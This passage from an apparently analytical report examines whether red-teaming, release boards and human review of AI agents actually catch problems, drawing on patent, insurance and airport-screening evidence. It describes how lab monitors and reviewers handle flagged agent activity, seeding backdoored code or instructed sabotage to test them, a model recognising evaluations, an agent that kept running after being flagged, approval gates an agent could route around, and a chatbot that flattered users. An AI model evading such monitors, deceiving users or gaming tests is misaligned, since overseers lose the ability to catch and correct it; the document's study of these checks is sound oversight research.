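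The letter is weak evidence of dissent against management, though people have cited it as a warning from inside the industry. It didn't ask any company to slow down at that time, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it, so an employee who signed was agreeing with management. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories signed anonymously.

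The signatures also show how little a count of objections reveals without an explanation. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's employees may have been the most worried about their company's work or the least afraid to speak. Anthropic may also have hired more people who already cared about the issue.

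According to Nolan, some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September. But the summer's incidents could also explain both pauses, so no one can tell what the letter contributed.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned on 8 September to warn the public about the dangers of AI. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but express fear in private (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Another Anthropic researcher said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

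Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). People as senior as Pachocki have doubts, though his statement wasn't an objection to releasing Astra.

Many managers share the concerns and continue anyway because they think rivals would overtake them if they stopped, so the problem is probably not that they never hear the concerns. If they are right about their rivals, even an excellent internal review process couldn't make the whole industry slow down, which is what the most worried employees want. But they are using competition as an excuse to overrule objections they know are sound if they are wrong.

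Whether public dissent is a healthy sign depends mainly on what happened before it. It is reassuring when employees have raised a concern internally, received a reasoned answer and remain free to disagree openly. It is much less reassuring when they go to a reporter because nobody inside would answer. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened, and an employee who complains to the press may simply have lost a fair argument. Silence would be no more reassuring, because employees may not be free to speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, The Hill reported.

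### When there are few objections

A red team may raise few objections because the model is sound or because the team had too little time. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 500. A team that tries 200 conversations has a 67 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.998<sup>200</sup>), while a team that tries 2,000 has a 2 per cent chance. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks.

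A red team's instructions can also affect how many problems it finds. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 different sets of instructions and had it carry out 22,500 attacks on five models. It succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. The finding about specificity is more secure because the researchers varied specificity deliberately, whereas the examples and definitions came from just five templates that also differed in other ways. People might also respond to instructions differently from the AI attacker. Still, a company could probably reduce the number of problems its red team finds by rewriting the instructions, without improving the model.

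*Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that repeating a red-team exercise may not broaden what it tests if the company chooses the red team in the same way each time.

Some red-team tests are inconclusive. The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Apollo could not get meaningful results when it examined Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, because the model was too aware that it was being tested. In a tally of objections, that would look the same as a clean result, so a useful record would list inconclusive tests separately.

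People may also keep quiet about problems they have found. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, more than half of whom had been doing it for under a year. They concluded that organisational resistance and inertia make red teaming less effective. They also describe earlier research in which pressure to launch products pushed ethical concerns aside and people took a personal risk by raising them. A junior tester in that situation might report a minor bug but not a reason to postpone the launch.

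### What to publish besides the total

An organisation could publish the share of red-team objections that it answered in writing. This is the easiest figure to check, because an auditor only has to confirm that each answer exists. A low share would be hard to excuse. A high share proves less, because "noted, within acceptable risk" also counts as a written answer, so an auditor would need to read a sample of the answers.

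The share of red-team objections that changed the release comes closer to measuring whether oversight works, but it depends on what people object to. A team can get a high share by raising only small problems that engineers are happy to fix. Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against every release could lower the share without making the company any less responsive.

It also helps to know which objections later events confirmed. Suppose two companies each receive 40 objections.

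| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised | 40 | 40 |
| Answered in writing | 38 | 38 |
| Changed the release | 10 | 10 |
| Overruled | 30 | 30 |
| Overruled, then confirmed by later events | 1 | 12 |

The two companies differ only in the last row. Company X was, as far as anyone can tell, nearly always right to overrule its testers, while Company Y was wrong to do so at least 40 per cent of the time.

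Checking whether later events confirmed an objection is mostly useful when the company overruled it. If the company vetoes the model or fixes the problem before release, nobody learns what harm would have followed. Some harms also stay hidden after release. Millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had started flattering them, and OpenAI knew within three days. But if a model quietly deceived a few users, the tester who had warned about it might never be proved right.

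When a problem emerges after release, the company can also check whether anyone had raised it beforehand. If nobody had, the company needs to find out whether the tests were too narrow or people were afraid to speak. If someone had, as with GPT-4o, the company needs to find out why the warning didn't change the decision.

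## What happens when rejections become a target?

If customers, auditors or investors start treating rejections as a sign of safety, AI companies will have a reason to produce more of them, whether or not their reviewers get better.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law originally concerned statistical patterns, which tend to break down once people try to use them for control. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included school tests, which are a fair guide to what children know until teachers start teaching to the test.

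Rejection counts are easy to inflate because refusals take little effort and are hard to check. A reviewer can refuse a case with one click and a vague reason. A mistaken veto rarely comes to light, because nobody uses the rejected model. The applicant has a reason to complain, but may find it easier to change a few words and resubmit.

### Filling a quota

Reviewer B in the earlier arithmetic rejects 3 of 20 bad cases and 25 of 980 sound ones. If B's manager sets a target rejection rate of 10 per cent, B has to reject 72 more cases. B would otherwise have approved 972 cases, 17 of them bad, so 72 picked at random would include only about 1.3 bad ones (72 × 17/972).

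B could instead lower the threshold for refusal, as in the earlier example, or refuse sound cases whose applicants are unlikely to argue.

| How B fills the quota | Bad cases rejected (of 20) | Sound cases rejected (of 980) | Rejection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 3 | 25 | 2.8% | 15% |
| Refuses at random | about 4 | about 96 | 10% | about 21% |
| Lowers the threshold | about 7 | about 93 | 10% | about 35% |
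| Refuses sound cases that nobody will defend | 3 | 97 | 10% | 15% |

If B meets the quota with random refusals, the rejection rate more than triples, while the catch rate rises by about six percentage points. The share of refusals that are justified falls from 11 per cent to 4 per cent. A quota does some good if B meets it by lowering the threshold, but that takes more effort than refusing at random, and B's manager would see 100 refusals either way.

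### The patent office that learned to say no

In the early 2000s, the US Patent and Trademark Office came under pressure to refuse more applications. Its examiners compare each application with earlier inventions and usually reject the first version. The applicant then argues against the rejection or narrows the claims, which define what the patent would cover. The office can't reject an application for good, because the applicant can always pay to continue the examination or file a related application, called a continuation.

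In 2001, Cecil Quillen and Ogden Webster argued that these second attempts made the office look much stricter than it was. An applicant who abandons one application and gets a patent on the next hasn't really been refused. They therefore subtracted continuing applications from the number of cases decided. If the office allows 60 applications and applicants abandon 40, the simple allowance rate is 60 per cent. If 25 of those 100 are continuing applications, the corrected rate is 60/75, or 80 per cent.

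The correction assumes that each continuing application replaces an abandoned one, but applicants also file continuations to claim something extra after a first application succeeds. With 45 continuing applications in the same example, the grant rate would be 60/55, or 109 per cent, which is impossible. Even so, the estimates led to a debate about high US grant rates that reached the reform proposals of the Federal Trade Commission and the National Academy of Sciences, according to Ebert (2005) in *Comment on “Patent Grant Rates at the United States Patent and Trademark Office”*.

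Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat avoided the problem in *Is the Patent Office a Rubber Stamp?* by following 9,960 first-time applications from January 2001. By June 2008, 70.5 per cent had become patents, applicants had abandoned 27.3 per cent (some for business reasons), and the rest were still pending. IPR in China's *Grant rates in the patent office* (2007) quotes the paper's estimates that the office rejected 15 to 20 per cent and that applicants amended their claims in about 40 per cent of the patents it issued. Lemley and Sampat concluded that the office was not a rubber stamp.

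A follow-up paper, *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (2008), cautioned that it was impossible to judge whether the grant rate was too high or too low without knowing how many applications deserved a patent. It also found that the most experienced examiners had a grant rate about 12 percentage points higher than the least experienced in the same technical fields, so an applicant's chances seemed to depend partly on luck.

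Allowance rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Techdirt's *Yes, President Obama's Patent Office Started Approving Basically All Patent Applications Again* (2014) reports that the US patent office put its 2013 allowance rate at 54 per cent, while researchers who adjusted for repeated attempts put it at 92 per cent. Carley and Hegde, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, followed 2.15 million applications from 1996 to 2013 and found that 55.8 per cent became patents without continuations.

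### A second look at approvals only

In 2000, the patent office introduced a "second pair of eyes" for certain business-method patents, which cover ways of doing business. Meurer (2009), in *Patent Examination Priorities*, explains that a second examiner reviewed applications that the first had allowed. The Federal Trade Commission praised the programme and wanted it expanded. The office extended it to every field in May 2005, according to Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*. Examiners could now expect a colleague to look for mistakes only when they allowed an application.

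USPTO's *Quality updates and initiatives* (2009) gives the office's figures for the decade. The error rate is the share of allowances the office later judged mistaken.

| Fiscal year | Allowed, as a share of cases closed | Error rate among allowances | Repeat requests, as a share of all filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70.9% | not given | 11.0% |
| 2004 | 62.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| 2005 | 58.7% | 4.6% | 14.4% |
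| 2006 | 53.6% | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| 2008 | 43.2% | 3.7% | 24.1% |
| 2009 | 40.6% | 3.1% | 29.9% |

By the patent office's measure, the error rate among the patents it issued fell by about two-fifths between 2004 and 2009, and the office credited the second review with part of the improvement. But most of the improvement came by 2006. Over the next two years, the allowance rate fell by another ten percentage points and the error rate rose slightly.

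The improvement also seems to have come with many wrong refusals. For every 1,000 cases it closed in 2004, the office allowed 625, about 33 of them wrongly. In 2009 it allowed 406, about 13 of them wrongly. It therefore allowed about 20 fewer bad applications per 1,000 cases, but also about 200 fewer of the kind its own reviewers considered sound. If the applications and the legal standard had stayed the same, about nine in ten of the extra refusals would have been mistakes.

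The second review can't explain the whole decline in the allowance rate, which had been falling for several years before the review covered every field. Patent filings also grew by almost a third between 2003 and 2008, and the newer applications may have been weaker. In 2007, the Supreme Court made it easier to reject an invention as obvious.

Many of the refusals weren't final, either. Crouch (2026), who tracks applications by filing month, found that 71 per cent of those from 2001 eventually became patents, compared with 59 per cent of those from May 2006. That 12-point drop is much smaller than the 30-point fall in the office's yearly figure. The two series don't cover the same applications, but the growth in repeat requests suggests that they differ because more applicants were paying for another round of examination and some got their patents later. The backlog grew from about 471,000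 applications in 2003 to 772,000 in 2008.

The office's appeal board upheld, at least in part, 62 per cent of the rejections it considered in 2006 and 73 per cent in 2009. This is some evidence that examiners were not rejecting applications at random to look strict, since one would expect the board to have overturned more rejections if they had been. But it is weak evidence about ordinary rejections, because few applicants appeal and the office filters cases before they reach the board. In 2009, after reading the applicant's written argument, the office allowed the application or reopened examination in about 41 per cent of appeals.

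Itinerant Patent Attorney's *New PTO Director Must Change the Agency's Culture* (2009) claimed that the patent office had begun penalising examiners for allowing marginal applications, though patent attorneys have an interest in easier approvals. In August 2009 the new director, David Kappos, acknowledged speculation that managers were encouraging examiners to reject applications in the belief that a lower allowance rate meant higher quality. In an e-mail reproduced in Patently-O's *Director Kappos* (2009), he told examiners that "patent quality does not equal rejection". An anonymous commenter on that post, who claimed to have spent about 20 years at the office, blamed the second review for scaring supervisors out of allowing applications. This does not prove that the office had a quota, but Kappos evidently thought the belief that rejection meant quality was common enough to need correcting.

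The allowance rate then rose again. Crouch puts it at 67 per cent for applications from 2010 and 82 per cent for those from early 2020. It is hard to tell from the allowance rate alone whether quality fell during this rise, or whether it improved during the earlier decline. Meurer wrote in 2009 that scholars knew very little about examiners' errors.

Business methods may also have been a poor first target for the second review. Allison and Tiller (2003) found that internet business-method patents were no worse than the average patent on several proxies for quality, and possibly better. Business methods nevertheless remained hard to patent. Their allowance rate in 2010 was 23.5 per cent, about half the rate for the whole office (Finnegan, 2011).

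Patent applicants learned to avoid the strict examiners. IPWatchdog's *Increasing Patent Allowance Rates by Selectively Targeting a More Technological Patent Class* (2011) explains how the patent office's contractor classifies inventions. An application for a social networking site, for example, might count as a business method or, in part, as database management. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) still advised applicants how to word claims so that they went to a more favourable group of examiners. Like the Utah officers who waited for a lenient judge, these applicants could respond to strict review without improving what they submitted.

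### When refusing saves money

If refusals are profitable, an organisation has a reason to refuse more even without a quota. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per person to cover people who would otherwise use its own Medicare programme, mostly Americans over 65. An insurer that refuses to pay for a scan keeps the money. Insurers require doctors to request approval in advance for many services, a process called prior authorisation.

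Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 7.7 per cent of nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of the denials, but they won 80.7 per cent of those appeals at least in part. For admission to nursing facilities that help people recover after a hospital stay, the health department's inspector general found in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* that the 19 insurers it examined reversed 95 per cent of appealed denials.

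| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Appeals won, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Government-run Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor with time to argue it, so we can't conclude that 81 per cent of all denials were mistaken. The insurer may also have been right to deny an original request that lacked documents the doctor supplied later.

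A random sample avoids the first problem because it includes denials that nobody appealed. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts examined 250 denials from one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13 per cent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, about a sixth of the share that succeed on appeal. If the same rate held in 2024, that would still be more than 500,000 of the year's 4.1 million denials.

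The industry's trade group responded by pointing out that insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018, as ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reported. That rate didn't answer the inspector general, who was asking whether the denials were correct.

Government-run Medicare denied a much larger share of requests than the private insurers did but lost far fewer appeals. It requires advance approval for only a short list of services, many with a history of unnecessary use, so its reviewers probably receive more requests that should be refused.

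Insurers can also change their denial rate by changing which services need approval. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 per cent. Each company issued about 13 denials per 100 members, even though UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times as high. An AI company could similarly raise its release board's rejection rate by sending it only the riskiest launches, or lower the rate by adding dozens of trivial ones.

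### Assigned objectors and real ones

Some organisations try to guarantee dissent by appointing a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. They also varied whether the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate.

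In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may feel they have considered the other side once they have heard someone who was assigned to argue it.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar difference among managers and other employees choosing what to read before a business decision. Groups usually preferred articles that supported their initial choice, and real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In later work, Schulz-Hardt and others found that real disagreement improved group decisions even when nobody had initially favoured the best option. An objection can therefore be useful even if it is wrong, because it makes others look again at the evidence.

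Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. All these experiments used short tasks, often with strangers. A professional red team that can attack a working model has much more to offer than a person reciting counterarguments.

Still, they suggest that requiring objections has a drawback. If every reviewer must raise two objections per release, colleagues can't easily tell which ones the reviewer believes. They could then listen politely to a serious warning without taking it seriously, as people do with a devil's advocate.

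### What manufactured dissent could look like in AI review

A company that wanted a better-looking record could produce refusals and objections in several ways.

| Form | Effect on the record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teams submit weak proposals for the board to refuse | More vetoes | Conjecture |
| The board attaches trivial conditions, such as rewording a notice | More conditioned releases | Conjecture for AI. The surveillance court's count of changed applications did mix major and minor changes |
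| A red team files objections that it has already agreed to withdraw before launch | More objections, all resolved on time | Conjecture |
| The board refuses a release, then approves nearly the same one | More vetoes, with little lasting effect | Conjecture for AI. Patent applicants and Utah police officers often succeeded on a later attempt |
| A company announces a pause that it would have taken anyway | A visible act of restraint | OpenAI and Anthropic did announce pauses in 2026. That either did so for show is conjecture |

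The rise in Anthropic's share price in November gives companies a motive for such pauses, but it doesn't show that any pause was insincere. The other forms would be hard for outsiders to detect because companies publish little about their internal reviews.

Weak proposals would be especially effective at raising the rejection rate. Suppose a team adds 80 hopeless proposals to B's original 1,000 cases, and B refuses them all. B has now refused 108 of 1,080 cases, or exactly 10 per cent. Anyone who counted the hopeless proposals as bad cases would credit B with catching 83 out of 100, but B would still be missing 17 of the 20 bad proposals that somebody wanted to launch.

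### When refusing is what gets punished

Many reviewers instead face pressure not to reject. A manager may regard each override as a delay, or require so much paperwork for one that reviewers stop overriding decisions.

Reviewer A, the skilled one in the earlier example, catches 18 of 20 bad cases and wrongly rejects 10 sound ones. Suppose A's manager wants no more than 10 rejections per 1,000 cases. If A judges cases just as well but rejects only the most obviously bad ones, A will make about 10 rejections, nearly all of them correct. That looks like an improvement, but A will now let through about 10 bad cases instead of two.

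The inspector general's nursing-facility review covers a company that reportedly applied such pressure. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14 per cent of them, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of the denials that people appealed. In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth's managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length that an algorithm predicted, and that staff who departed from it risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and didn't decide coverage.

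If STAT's account is right, naviHealth's records would show people agreeing with the algorithm almost every time, whatever they thought of its predictions. The inspector general's figures don't show whether the algorithm caused the denials. They concern admission to a facility, while the target was for the length of the stay.

The same could happen with AI agents. A company that judges programmers by how much work their agents finish gives them a reason to approve requests, because every refusal slows the agent down. The approval log would then partly measure the programmers' incentives.

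### Counting without rewarding

Organisations can still count rejections despite Goodhart's law, but the rate is more trustworthy when nobody's pay or reputation depends on it. A company could tell its reviewers that it has no preferred rate, and treat a sudden change in the rate only as a reason to read some of the cases.

Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to post their denial rates online, and regulators hope people will use them to choose a plan. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that insurers need to publish only percentages, not the number of requests. An insurer could therefore lower its published rate by requiring approval for services it almost always approves, which would create more work for doctors without helping any patient. AI companies that published their veto rates could similarly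 change them by choosing what to submit for review.

Several measures together are harder to game than one, provided that cheating to improve one makes another worse. If B fills the quota at random, an auditor who reads a sample of the refusals will find that far fewer are justified. If A refuses too little, the auditor will find more bad cases in a sample of the approvals. By 2009, the patent office was planning to look at examiners with unusually high allowance rates and at those who rejected the same application repeatedly, which would give examiners some reason to avoid both kinds of mistake.

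Independent checks on refusals also help. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has no such automatic step for its private insurers. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials themselves, compared with 47 per cent for the Medicaid insurers. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that insurers may look more carefully at an appeal when they know an outsider could see it next. The two programmes differ in other ways, so the gap may have other causes.

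Adding measures doesn't help if the same trick improves all of them. The 80 hopeless proposals would raise B's rejection rate, B's apparent catch rate and the share of B's refusals that an auditor considers justified. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to ask whether anyone had meant to launch the refused proposals, for example by checking which had staff, a budget or a customer.

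## What evidence would separate working review from a formality?

The most direct way to estimate a reviewer's catch rate is to plant bad cases and count how many the reviewer rejects. The tester should also plant sound cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every bad one.

Scores on seeded cases also make the ordinary rejection rate more useful. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example both refuse 2.8 per cent of cases, so even if every refusal were a mistake, each would be refusing at most about 3 per cent of sound cases. If A also refuses 90 per cent of realistic bad seeds, A must be good at telling bad cases from sound ones, whereas if B refuses only 15 per cent of them, B is only a little better than chance.

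### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience with seeding. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener notices. Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) compared screeners' scores on projected images with their results in covert tests at a European airport, using four years of data on 728 screeners, 1.2 million projected images and nearly 1,200 covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's projected-image score, the odds of catching the real item in a covert test rose by almost half. This is good evidence that seeds can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones, although it comes from one airport,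 and an earlier study found the link in one data set but not in another.

Screeners caught 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught among projected images. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of planted test cases will therefore probably catch less than 90 per cent of real threats.

The result also depends on how hard the tests are. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners in Los Angeles missed bomb parts in 75 per cent of 70 covert tests, and that screeners at Chicago O'Hare caught the tester in 40 per cent of 75 tests. These American screeners may have been much worse than the European ones, or their tests may have been harder. At the European airport, the odds of catching an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. Two AI companies could therefore compare catch rates only if they used the same seeds, or seeds of similar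 difficulty.

### Planting flaws in an AI company's work

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of AI agents that do much of a company's research, and reporting the share of these seeded flaws that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research, where they work, has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks in a similar way, but they write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. The 1,053-tester study planted a dangerous command, but it tested hired users, not a company's own safety reviewers.

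A test of the whole process can give a very different result from a test of the reviewers alone. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI has filtered and summarised the rest. Suppose monitors flag 90 per cent of planted flaws, the filter passes half of those to a person, and the person recognises 80 per cent of what arrives. The process would catch 36 per cent of the flaws (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). A company that published only its reviewers' 80 per cent would mislead readers about how much its oversight catches.

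*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test, in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results and count how often the company notices. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate, because the company would need an isolated copy of its research environment. A controlled test also doesn't quite measure how much oversight happens in normal work.

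Testers can use old cases as well as invented ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests first evaluating past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, then giving the same cases to reviewers at their normal workload. The difference between the decisions gives an idea of what reviewers miss because they are busy. Both kinds of test case can only show how reviewers handle known kinds of failure.

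### Twenty seeds or a hundred?

A small number of planted errors can identify a very bad reviewer but can't measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 38 per cent. The upper limit is 38 per cent because a reviewer with that catch rate would catch 3 or fewer of the 20 only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

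| Bad seeds caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

Twenty planted bad cases are enough to tell A from B, but not to tell a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of bad cases from one who catches 90 per cent. Even a reviewer who catches all twenty may miss one bad case in six in the long run.

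Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year.

The airport added a projected image to about 2.9 per cent of bags, so a screener had to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 projected images. Someone who approves agent actions all day could review 3,400 actions in a few weeks. At the same seeding rate, a team of safety reviewers who read 50 records a week would need more than a year to see 100 seeded records. The company could seed more records, but reviewers might then become more alert than they are in normal work, because people notice common targets more often than rare ones.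 It could also pool the results to test the team as a whole, without ranking its members.

### Reviewers who learn to spot the seeds

Seeds stop working if reviewers recognise them. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. Suppose a third of a company's seeds look artificial, and its reviewers catch all of those but only 40 per cent of the rest. They would score 60 per cent, although their real catch rate was 40 per cent.

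Memory can have the same effect. The average score at the European airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. A typical screener saw 345 projected images every six months, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, so screeners must have seen many more than once. As scores approached the maximum, the test also became worse at distinguishing good screeners from average ones.

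Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the items that nearly everyone catches and checking images for visible flaws. An AI company could also ask people outside the review team to pick out the seeded cases from among real ones. If they can tell them apart without judging the content, the reviewers probably can too. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US airport security agency, calls this a "game of cat and mouse", in which testers invent harder tests whenever officers learn to detect the old ones.

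Immediate feedback can mislead reviewers. When a screener reports a suspicious bag, the system shows whether the threat was a projected image. If it wasn't, the screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A programmer who suspects that a strange command is a test could make a similar mistake, so it may be better to give feedback at the end of the day.

The organisation also has to act on the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined whether the airport agency's covert tests from 2016 to early 2018 produced good information and led to fixes. Its nine recommendations included improving the quality of the test results and setting deadlines for the main steps in dealing with weaknesses.

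### A blind second review

A second reviewer can judge a random sample of real cases without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. This can reveal mistakes that no tester thought to plant. The sample should include rejections as well as approvals, because reviewers who know that only their approvals will be rechecked have a reason to reject too many cases, as the patent office's examiners did.

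The second review would quickly distinguish A from B, mainly because of their refusals.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Justified refusals | 18 of 28 | 3 of 28 |
| Bad cases among approvals | 2 of 972 | 17 of 972 |
| Chance that 100 random approvals include no bad case | 80% | 16% |

Rereading B's 28 refusals takes little time and shows that most were mistakes. It doesn't show how many bad cases B approved, and a sample of 100 approvals gives only a rough answer. If the sample contained two bad cases, the best estimate would be that B approved 19 bad cases in all and caught about 13 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval for two in 100 runs from 0.2 to 7 per cent, so B's true catch rate could be anywhere from 4 to 56 per cent. A larger sample would narrow that range, and so would sampling more heavily from the riskiest approvals and adjusting for that afterwards.

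Second reviewers make mistakes too, which is a serious problem when bad cases are rare. Suppose a second reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad cases and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones. If they reread all of B's approvals, they would object to about 15 bad cases and 48 sound ones. An auditor who counted every disagreement as B's error would be wrong about three-quarters of the time. A third person needs to settle the disagreements, and the organisation should publish how often its second reviewers agree with each other.

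The second reviewer also needs more than the file the first one saw. Someone who reread only the surveillance applications would have missed most of the errors the Inspector General found.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes time, but it shows how often reviewers disagree with the machine and how often they then defer to it. The paper also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing. That claim is too strong for small samples. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a person checks 200, there is an 82 per cent chance that the person never sees an error.

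### Later damage and reading time

The later outcomes of approved cases provide evidence that doesn't depend on another reviewer's opinion. A company could follow each approved agent action for 30 days and record whether anyone had to reverse it, whether it caused an outage, and whether a customer complained. It should decide what counts as damage before looking at the outcomes, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it went wrong.

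Outcomes are a slow and noisy measure, though. If each bad approval has a one-in-ten chance of causing visible damage, B's 17 bad approvals would cause none about 17 per cent of the time, and A's two would cause some about 19 per cent of the time. After 1,000 cases, B would therefore look at least as good as A about 23 per cent of the time. Outcomes become much more useful over tens of thousands of actions, or when one damaging approval leads investigators to others like it.

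Review time is weaker evidence but is easy to collect. The organisation records how long each case was open and compares that with the length of the text, as the researchers did with Utah's search warrants. A reviewer who approves a 2,000-word plan in 15 seconds can't have read it all. A ten-minute review proves very little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else while the case was open. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave the page open deliberately.

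The share of approvals made too quickly for careful review is a better figure to publish than the average review time. The organisation can set the minimum time by timing competent people on similar cases. It should make exceptions for near-copies of cases the reviewer has already studied.

### Does a refusal stop anything?

These methods test whether decisions depend on the case, but testing whether a rejection is binding requires following what happens after it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval request to its final effect. The tester checks whether a rejection blocks every route to that effect and whether the agent must request approval again after changing the action. The paper's author had built an approval queue to reserve some decisions for people, and it failed this audit.

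The tester should attempt the forbidden action on an isolated copy of the system. If the gate fails on the live system, the action will actually happen. Planted cases carry the same risk, because a reviewer may approve them.

The delay before a refusal takes effect also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A company could log this as a successful intervention even though the agent had hours to do damage. They propose publishing the full time from the agent's action to the fix. They also warn about surges in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags for human review and staff kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody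 knows by how much.

### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Pilots have written criteria for a stable approach to the runway, such as limits on speed and rate of descent. If an approach breaks them, airline policy is normally to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. About 96 per cent of approaches are stable, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Of the other 4 per cent, only about 3 per cent lead to a go-around.

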